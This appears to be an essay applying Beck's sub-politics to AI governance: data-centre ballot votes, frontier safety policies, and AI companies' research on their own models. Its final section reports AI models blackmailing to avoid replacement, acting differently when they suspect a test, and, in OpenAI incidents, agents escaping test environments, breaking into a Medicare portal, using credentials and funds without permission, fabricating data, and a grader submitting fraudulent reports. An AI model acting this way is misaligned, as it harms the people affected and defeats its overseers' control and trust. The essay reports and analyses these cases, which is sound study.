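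In *Rethinking subpolitics*, Holzer and Sørensen (2003) try to rescue the concept by looking at how people without political office get their way. They identify two sources of influence: the power to reward or punish, and "uncertainty absorption", which occurs when someone draws a conclusion from unclear evidence and others act on the conclusion without examining the evidence.

Brent Spar illustrates both. Drivers punished Shell by buying petrol elsewhere, just as a company can punish a government by investing elsewhere. Shell and Greenpeace each gave the public a single figure for what was in the tanks, although the contents were uncertain. This version of the concept explains more than Beck's. For instance, it implies that people with nothing to withhold must rely on being believed, so a factual error can hurt a campaign group more than an oil company.

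The labels "passive" and "active" work less well. Holzer and Sørensen count a firm's threat to move production elsewhere as passive sub-politics, although such a threat is deliberate. A company may also begin by changing society unintentionally and later lobby hard to keep its freedom to do so. The labels describe typical motives, so one still has to check the motives in each case.

Holzer and Sørensen are also unsure whether it would be desirable to put all such decisions under democratic control. Active sub-politics may also be weaker than its admirers hope. They cite a 1996 Danish survey in which about 30 per cent of consumers counted as "political", meaning that concern for the community guided what they bought. Only 40 per cent of this group thought that buying this way was a good way to gain political influence.

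### Forty-one votes on data centres

People who live beside a planned data centre are in a weaker position than Shell's customers. They may buy nothing from the company that wants to build it, in which case they can't boycott it. But a data centre needs land, water and electricity, and local voters in the United States often have some power over these.

Such votes took place in 10 states on 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures that would restrict the construction of data centres. The total is right but the description is wrong, because 13 of the measures would have helped data centres or expressed support for them. Voters rejected those 13. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026) gives a full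 breakdown from Ballotpedia, an organisation that tracks American elections.

| What voters did | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Approved full bans | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Approved partial bans | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Approved six-month moratoriums | 3 | Maine |
| Approved zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin |
| Approved non-binding statements of opposition | 2 | Illinois |
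| Rejected rezoning, a new land use or negotiating terms | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada |
| Rejected non-binding statements of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rejected a review requirement for certain developments | 1 | North Dakota |

The last row shows the industry's only win, in the town of Harwood. Nine of the 41 measures had no legal force, including all seven in Illinois. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, names five Ohio communities that approved outright bans, but Ballotpedia counts three, probably because it treats a ban with narrow exceptions as partial.

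A result of 40 to 1 exaggerates how united Americans are, since towns tend to hold such votes where a project or a protest is already under way. But opposition extends beyond those towns. Ohio already has more than 200 data centres, and Trapnell cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new ones.

Voters told reporters that they worried about how much water, electricity and land data centres use, the pressure on local grids, and noise from cooling systems and generators. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, also mentions energy bills and local control. The arguments in favour were jobs, investment and property tax revenue.

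These votes fit only part of Beck's definition of direct politics. Several were initiatives, which residents can put on the ballot by petition, so they bypassed elected representatives. But the votes had the full protection of the law, and most of the results were binding. Political parties were also involved. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, made data centres central to his Ohio Senate campaign, called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers", and won.

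A local ballot avoids the main democratic faults of a boycott. Each resident has one vote, however much electricity they use, and supporters of a project can vote too. Residents can also vote before construction begins, so Beck's complaint that the public debates a technology only after firms have invested in it does not apply. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters rejected four proposals to rezone residential land for industry, which would have allowed data centres there.

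The local vote, however, excluded people elsewhere who would benefit from the computing power and people in the next town, where the developer may go instead. Biotechnology companies around Boston similarly chose between towns in the 1970s and 1980s.

The measures were also formal votes on where data centres can be built, and a company that meets their conditions can still train any model it likes. Grove City in Ohio now requires voter approval for any development that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or needs over 500,000 gallons of water daily. Janesville in Wisconsin requires it for any project costing over $450 million on one former industrial site. Perry, another Ohio community, wants financial guarantees from large developers that seek certain tax breaks.

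Cambridge's 1977 ordinance went further because it regulated the experiments themselves. Residents had feared that an organism might escape from a particular building into their streets, so a rule for that building addressed the danger. The main effects of an AI model, however, do not depend on where its computers are. Voters who refuse a data centre can avoid the noise and the strain on the local grid, but the company can train the same model in another state and sell it to their employers. Of the concerns in the press reports, the closest to AI itself is the economic impact of AI development, which Betz mentions, and towns can do little about that through zoning.

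Enough refusals might still slow AI development by making computing power scarcer and more expensive, though that would take many more votes than these. The slowdown would be a side effect of decisions about land and water, much as the firms Beck described changed society through decisions about profit. Ballotpedia recorded six earlier votes, all against data centres, and listed three more for December: two in Clarksville, Arkansas, on bonds for data centre projects, and one in Mandan, North Dakota, on a ban.

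## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its rivals, 2023 to 2026

Local votes on data centres do not decide which models a company may train or how dangerous those models may become. Since 2023, AI companies have mostly decided these questions for themselves. Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In a frontier safety policy, a company states which abilities it would treat as dangerous in a model and what it will do when they appear.

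Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It credited the general idea to ARC Evals (now METR), a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The policy deals only with catastrophes, which Anthropic (2023) defined as devastation directly caused by a model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

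Applying Beck's concepts here extends his argument, since he died before any company had such a policy. The extension is natural because a few private firms are making decisions that could affect everyone.

### How a threshold triggers safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model at which the company must introduce stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains four thresholds, each linked to an AI Safety Level (ASL), a grade of protection modelled on laboratory biosafety levels.

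| Area | What the model can do | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, lower threshold | Significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 for deployment and security |
| Weapons, higher threshold | Substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4, which Anthropic had not yet worked out |
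| AI research, lower threshold | Do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 for security, and a written case that the company has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals |
| AI research, higher threshold | Dramatically speed up the development of more capable AI | At least ASL-4 for security |

The deployment standard limits what users can get a model to do. The security standard protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without those limits.

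Anthropic's own staff do most of the testing. Under Version 2.2, they had to test a model thoroughly if it was much more capable than the last one tested, or if six months of smaller improvements had accumulated. They first worked out how someone might use the model to cause a catastrophe and which abilities that would take, then tested for those abilities and tried to get the model's best performance. They used versions without safety training, because a model may refuse to do something it is able to do. Finally, they estimated how much the results might improve before the next round of tests.

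The strictest part of the procedure was the burden of proof. If staff could not show that a model was well below a threshold, the company had to treat the model as having crossed it. The residents' board in Cambridge placed a similar burden on Harvard and MIT in 1976, but the universities had to convince outsiders.

At Anthropic, staff had to convince their own chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. These two made what Version 2.2 calls the "ultimate determination". Before going ahead, they had to inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to choose some of its directors, but they did not need either's approval. This is close to Beck's description of the clinic, where the same people make the rules and carry them out.

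### The stricter safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic first moved to a higher safety level, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3 protections but that a later one might. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing them in advance.

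The tests on Claude Opus 4 did not show whether it had crossed the lower weapons threshold. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the stricter protections, but applied them as a precaution. It reserved the right to loosen them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

The main new safeguard against misuse by users was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that scan requests and answers in real time and block material that would help someone build such weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. They were meant to stop people from extracting long chains of instructions, not single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin. The company also offered rewards for finding ways around the classifiers, so that it could retrain them.

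Anthropic used more than 100 security measures to protect the weights. For example, it required two people to authorise access and began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, this limit would make them slow to copy out and give the company a better chance of noticing a theft.

Anthropic's record on safeguards is better than that of the pesticide manufacturers of the 1960s. It paid for safeguards before anyone had shown that its model was dangerous, when no American law required them. It could act quickly because its staff knew what the model could do, whereas a legislature would first have had to find out.

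The evidence, however, came from the company that wanted to sell the model. The public also learned of the decision only when Claude Opus 4 came out, so nobody outside the company could object in time.

Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard shortly before having to meet it. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, and its only substantive change was to a footnote about employees who might steal the weights. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, but the new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning anyone who already had access to the systems that process the weights or could ask for it. Anthropic explained that terrorists were more likely to get around a model's restrictions than to steal it, and that few employees were capable of theft. This is a reasonable argument about weapons,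 but a company that has to satisfy an outside regulator cannot change the standard itself a week before an inspection.

Anthropic also said later that it had met the standard at reasonable cost. The episode therefore showed that the company would keep a promise when the expense was manageable, but not what would happen if a safeguard threatened its market position.

### From a promise to a recommendation

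Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026. It made the policy stricter by adding a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and one for state weapons programmes in March 2025, but loosened it in other ways. A model that could copy itself and survive without human help had originally triggered stricter safeguards, but from October 2024 it triggered only further tests. In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its promise to define each safety level before it built models that might need it.

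On its page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) also reports four breaches of its own rules in the first year. One set of tests finished three days late. Staff replaced the prescribed test of a model's autonomy without first amending the policy. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and in one area the tests were not designed to show that a model was as far below the threshold as the policy required. The company judged that all four posed minimal risk.

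In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded partly by changing the policy's text. It doubled the interval between tests from three months to six, clarified the rule about replacing tests, and dropped the fixed safety margin because nobody knew how to measure it. Its explanations are plausible, since testing to a tight deadline can produce worse tests. But a Cambridge laboratory that broke the 1977 ordinance could not rewrite it, and faced a fine or closure.

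By early 2026 it had become hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Claude models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Passing did not prove that the risk was high either, because knowing biology is different from making a weapon in a laboratory. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Beck had complained that evidence about a new medical technique comes too late for its critics, and in this case even the developer could not get the evidence in time.

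The lower threshold for AI research raised a similar problem. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the old policy. The largest change concerned pausing. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's early description of the policy, said that perhaps the policy's most notable feature was a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the company's safety measures fell behind. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, also describes this as a commitment. Version 2.2 still contained the sentence "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

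The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now mostly in the second group. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also says it "would strongly consider" a pause in other circumstances, which leaves the decision to the company.

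### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in the post that announced it. The test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act. The American government had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and federal discussion of AI safety had made little progress. And a single company probably could not implement some of the higher safeguards alone. The post cites a report by the research organisation RAND that found that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

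These reasons rest on an argument about competition. The danger to the public depends on every company that builds powerful models. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused.

This could well be true in some circumstances, but the argument takes the behaviour of rivals as given, while Anthropic's general strategy assumes that it can influence them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "Race to the Top" in which rivals copy good practices because they want to attract the same staff and customers. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice made the difference, and says those companies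 then become much more interested in it. If that works for smaller practices, a pause might also put pressure on competitors. Nobody knows whether it would, because no company has tried a long one. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before finding out whether keeping it would do harm.

Anthropic deserves credit for retreating openly, which at least lets critics see what has changed. It could have kept the promise and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them. The company says it considered this and decided it would undermine the policy's purpose.

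Version 3.4 still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors are doing. If Anthropic is about to build a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no one else will soon do so, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have catastrophic risk under control, it will match their safeguards before continuing.

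Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and at least one is careless. That is the most dangerous case and probably the most likely, since Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would also need to know a lot about its competitors' secret work before either promise could bind it, and it concedes that it often won't.

The threshold for AI research also changed. Version 3.4 has no separate threshold for a model that can do an entry-level researcher's job. The threshold is now met if a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace for reasons that plausibly include automation. In July the company added that a steady overall pace would not count, even if AI dramatically sped up research while other factors slowed it down.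 Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement and admits that this has been hard to define. Part of the old concern now falls under a new threshold for models that could commit sabotage because people rely on them heavily and give them access to sensitive systems.

In exchange for the weaker promises, the company has to publish more. Every three to six months it issues a Risk Report describing what its models can do, what safeguards they have, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining danger. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress. If it defends a decision by arguing that other companies' models create much the same danger, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. This is a stronger internal check than the old policy had, and it applies to the argument that a competing company would be most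 tempted to use.

Most of these measures, like most of the checks in Beck's differential politics, produce information. A reader of a Risk Report can learn that Anthropic considers a danger serious and has decided to continue, but cannot stop the company.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect, so the public can comment only after the decision. Anthropic needs only its own board's approval, whereas British embryo researchers have to persuade Parliament before they can exceed the 14-day limit.

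### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic says its policy encouraged others, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require companies to publish such documents. This is good evidence that company rules have the advantage of letting a firm try out an idea that legislators later make compulsory. It also means that the first company to write a policy greatly influenced what the law later required of it.

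The three companies divide the decision slightly differently. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 leaves approval to internal councils at DeepMind and Google. None of the companies gives a regulator or the public a vote.

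All three policies allow for a rival going ahead without safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 version lets the company relax its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not add meaningfully to the overall danger, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic reached much the same position a year later.

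OpenAI's conditions are the most specific of the three, but being more careful than the least careful company is an undemanding standard. If every firm ties its restraint to the others', one reckless competitor can lead all of them to loosen their rules. The firms would not need to coordinate, since each could change its own policy and cite the others' behaviour.

Amending the documents is easy at all three companies. OpenAI's leadership approves changes after its Safety Advisory Group reviews them, and the company reviews its framework at least once a year. Google DeepMind expected its framework to change as research advanced and has revised it several times. Anthropic has the most formal procedure because it requires a board vote, but the company still issued five new versions in the first seven months of 2026.

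Outside researchers have found shortcomings in all these policies. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible for doing so. The scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent, so even the highest scorer could have improved considerably by copying its rivals. Most companies did not state numerically how much risk they would accept, or specify the level of capability at which they would stop development.

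These scores need careful interpretation. A precise number in a safety policy might mean very little, because nobody has data on AI catastrophes comparable to the millions of flights from which an aircraft manufacturer can estimate the chance of an engine failure. The researchers also graded only documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document says. Their results predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

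Checking behaviour is harder for outsiders because the companies hold most of the evidence. Anthropic's list of four breaches is useful, but the company chose what to report and judged how serious each breach was. Version 3.4 of the policy provides for an outside review of compliance roughly once a year. The reviewers check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe.

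### Shareholders, critics and a six-week delay

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It says the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and accuses it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff.

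*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises three more specific charges made by the organisers: that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The second charge is true. The statement goes further and says that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" is an unfair description of the February revision, because the company announced it and explained its reasons at length. The word fits the May 2025 footnote better, although Anthropic recorded that change too.

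The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the signatories as a rare coalition. They were an example of the "coalitions of opposites" that Beck expected politics from below to produce. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the leaders of several groups that want to halt AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Some signatories run or helped to found other AI companies. A person who wants AI to advance faster can hardly object that Anthropic pauses too little, so the signatures show wide distrust of the company but no agreement about what it should do.

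The timing gave the critics a chance to reach investors, who have power over the company because they can refuse to buy its shares. Unlike the drivers who boycotted Shell, however, investors who refuse give up a possible profit. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the centre's own newsletter, report that the sale raised more than $81 billion, the most in history, and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The statement had over 1,000 signatories by 24 November, but it evidently did not deter investors.

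The day after the statement appeared, Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had signed it, published *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* under the name So8res (2026). He considers the usual defence of such companies, that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than others. He is unsure whether this justifies building a technology that might kill everyone, but he argues that anyone who accepts the defence has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that make the race seem unavoidable. By that standard, publishing recommendations for the industry is not enough.

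On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic had decided that the models needed better security and better alignment (the match between a model's goals and behaviour and what its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for a company whose American competitors are so close behind.

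Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, gives a much lower estimate of the delay's effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's staff can continue other research and improve their methods while they wait.

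The two judgements are about different things. Amodei was describing how the delay might set Anthropic back and what his staff could do with the time. A company can lose six weeks on its next product even if the most dangerous models arrive only a few days later. The delay is worthwhile if it leads to better protection for the weights, but it hardly slows AI development, so it gives the rest of society almost no extra time to prepare.

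Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment, before it uses a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. This decision is less conspicuous but may matter more. Lifland's group estimates that keeping this up would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, so the comparison between the measures is more informative than the exact figures.

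Nine months after it gave up the duty to pause, Anthropic chose to delay training. This counts against critics who took the February change to mean that it would never slow down. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security breach at another company, Hugging Face, had forced OpenAI to pause training too.

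A voluntary delay is still a weaker safeguard than a promised one. Anthropic started the delay by its own choice and can decide when to end it, and nobody outside the company knows what standard the next model has to meet before training starts. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had raised this objection in September after an earlier temporary slowdown, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

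Amodei rejects a complete halt, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes that companies can make the risks very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Lifland thinks reducing the risk so far would take many years of slower development. The United States is not that far ahead of China, so he wants an immediate pause in research and an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. If the attempt failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without letting China win.

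Amodei and Lifland agree that governments should be able to block both the release of a dangerous model and its training or use inside a company. Beck expected firms to defend their freedom to invest, but Amodei, who heads one, is asking the state to limit that freedom. His critics, however, say the company has lobbied against actual bills. Lifland expects bitter disputes over individual decisions because nobody can yet measure the risks reliably, but he would rather have those disputes than trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

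## AI companies' research on the dangers of their own models

Much of the evidence in the dispute over Anthropic's safety policy came from Anthropic itself. Frontier AI companies employ people to find out how their models fail, deceive or cause harm. It is as if Beck's chemist and the fish biologist who finds the chemist's insecticide in a lake worked for the same employer. In-house researchers should discover harms sooner than outsiders would, because they can observe the models during development. But the company also decides what they study and when they publish.

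### What the companies study

Staff test a new model before release, partly to see whether it has crossed a threshold in the company's safety policy. The company then publishes some of the results in a system card, a report that accompanies the model. Researchers also set up artificial situations to provoke misbehaviour. Since September 2026, OpenAI has regularly published reports on incidents in which its models did things nobody had authorised.

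Outsiders rely heavily on the documents AI companies publish about their own models. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the independent research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen tests of hacking ability into one index. Many of the scores came from OpenAI's system cards or Anthropic's announcements. Some of the tests were also the companies' own, such as OpenAI's 15 simulated computer networks. Epoch AI could recalculate the results of those tests but could not repeat the tests themselves.

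In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a post on OpenAI's research blog, Sheahan (2026) acknowledges that tests before release miss some failures, which appear only once the public is using a model. Beck made a similar point about new medical techniques. OpenAI proposes having other AI models search real conversations for user reactions that suggest something went wrong.

### The blackmail experiment

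Anthropic first described its best-known safety experiment in the system card for Claude 4, published in May 2025. Willison quotes the passage in *Agentic Misalignment*. Testers gave Claude Opus 4 emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the change was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

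A month later, Anthropic published a full study of what it called agentic misalignment, meaning misalignment in models that can act by themselves, for instance by sending emails or running programs. According to The Decoder, the researchers tested 16 models, including some from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) explains that each model controlled an email account at a simulated company and could read sensitive messages and send its own without anyone's approval. To put the model under pressure, the researchers had the company plan to replace it in some versions. In others, the company changed direction in a way that conflicted with the model's assigned goal, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Agentic misalignment* (2025). Nobody told the models to do harm, and the researchers recorded whether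 they still resorted to blackmail or passed secrets to a competitor.

Anthropic reported that, in the main blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the manager in 96 per cent of runs. The rate was 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

The experiment shows that the training these companies gave their models had not ruled out blackmail, even though all of them train their models to refuse harmful requests. The figures are not estimates of how often a model would blackmail someone in a real office. The researchers had deliberately closed off the harmless ways out, and they put the affair in a small set of emails where the model could hardly overlook it. A human employee would have thousands of messages and other options, such as going to a union representative.

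An artificial scenario can also make a model look safer than it is. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the manager in about 55 per cent of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent when it concluded that it was in a test. The model sorted the runs itself, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on any reassuring result from a test that a model can recognise.

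Anthropic published an embarrassing finding about its own flagship product. But the follow-up study also served the company's interests, because it emphasised that competitors' models behaved the same way. A university group could have run the same experiment, since most of the models were available to any paying customer. Companies have a much greater advantage in studying what their models do during training and internal testing, because only they have the records.

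When the study came out, Anthropic said it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use. Within about a year, OpenAI had many records of its agents breaking rules outside simulated offices.

### Incidents at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI treated this as a security breach and disclosed it the next day. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) recounts another episode, which OpenAI handled very differently.

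From 24 May, OpenAI agents working on timed research tasks passed answers to one another through a German wiki for software developers. They left roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A moderator began deleting the posts in June. Someone using OpenAI's network started browsing the wiki on 21 June, and the editing stopped the following day. The episode became public on 4 September, when researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a reconstruction based on the wiki's edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed it.

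The company explained that it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question", to write about in publications such as system cards. This is plausible, since it had already described similar behaviour in its research. But the choice of category mattered in practice, because a company tells those affected if it calls something a security incident, but can wait until it has something to publish if it calls the same thing a research finding. The wiki, which only outsiders brought to light, is the clearest evidence that in-house research can leave out a significant episode.

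OpenAI announced a disclosure procedure on 16 September, along with six reports. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how the procedure works. Any employee can flag a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams. The company publishes a case within six business days if it is ready, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, often involving other organisations, take longer. Employees who want to disclose a case but are overruled can appeal to senior management.

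No one outside OpenAI can use that appeal. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, points out that the whole procedure is voluntary, so the company can still withhold cases.

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most took place in May or June and that OpenAI often discovered them months later. The article dates the earliest case to January 2026, but one of the September reports includes an example from October 2025.

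In one case, a model looking for earnings figures in a California county used exposed login credentials without permission. When it failed to find the figures, it invented them. Another model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. A third found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and made a payment from it to complete a test. In its written reasoning, it considered whether it had permission, then treated the money as effectively abandoned.

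These agents were trying to finish a task that someone had given them. Their behavior resembles the half of Anthropic's 2025 study in which models did harm to achieve an assigned goal more than the half in which they tried to avoid replacement. A few cases are harder to classify, such as the 27 summaries OpenAI found in which an unreleased model had written notes to itself about disregarding its usual constraints.

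The hospital case also exposed a weakness in training. AI companies use other models as automated graders, and training makes the behaviour they reward more likely. The grader in this case did not consistently flag the unauthorised access. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, has argued that graders may have rewarded successful cheating in earlier training, which would help explain the Hugging Face breach. On 6 October, a grader itself tried to submit fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

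OpenAI responded partly by improving its graders and monitoring more of its training and testing. It also strengthened its security controls and stopped models from using the live internet during training and evaluation. Cutting off internet access is a simple measure that removes the opportunity for many of these incidents without relying on one AI system to judge another correctly. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, partly agreed, telling Fried and Sabin that models had advanced faster than expected but that the company could also improve some things.

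Chen, a senior researcher at a company that was still scaling, also said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to responsibly scale at maximum speed".

### The breach of the Medicare portal

The incident with the greatest political effect took place in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament after a senator's request.

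Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for public tip-offs. Nobody noticed the email until the next afternoon. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, but the prime minister's office didn't hear about it until 19 September.

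The prime minister's office therefore heard of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, then knew about it for at least 29 days without telling the agency. The Australian government was also slow, and accounted for the last nine days.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that disclosure of the breach had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might have been affected.

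Ministers had to answer for a company's conduct, as in Beck's account of borrowed legitimacy, and government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready to explain it. But Albanese did not defend the company, and the breach has strengthened his government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. This is a reasonable example of Beck's suggestion that responsibility for side effects could help politicians regain power.

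The case also supports OpenAI's claim to be doing something useful. The government learned of the hole in its own portal from the company whose agent had used it, and no outside researcher had the records needed to find it. But this dependence on OpenAI is a problem for judging the damage, because the company did the review itself. It told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information, which may well be right.

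### A warning that attracted customers

Project Glasswing is a good test of Beck's claim that criticism makes science expand. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026, after concluding that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. It gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could find flaws in their software before attackers did, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

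A sceptic might see this research as marketing. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that model releases and their documentation should be interpreted "as advertising designed primarily to attract customers and investors". But advertising can be accurate, and outsiders have tested the companies' claims in this case.

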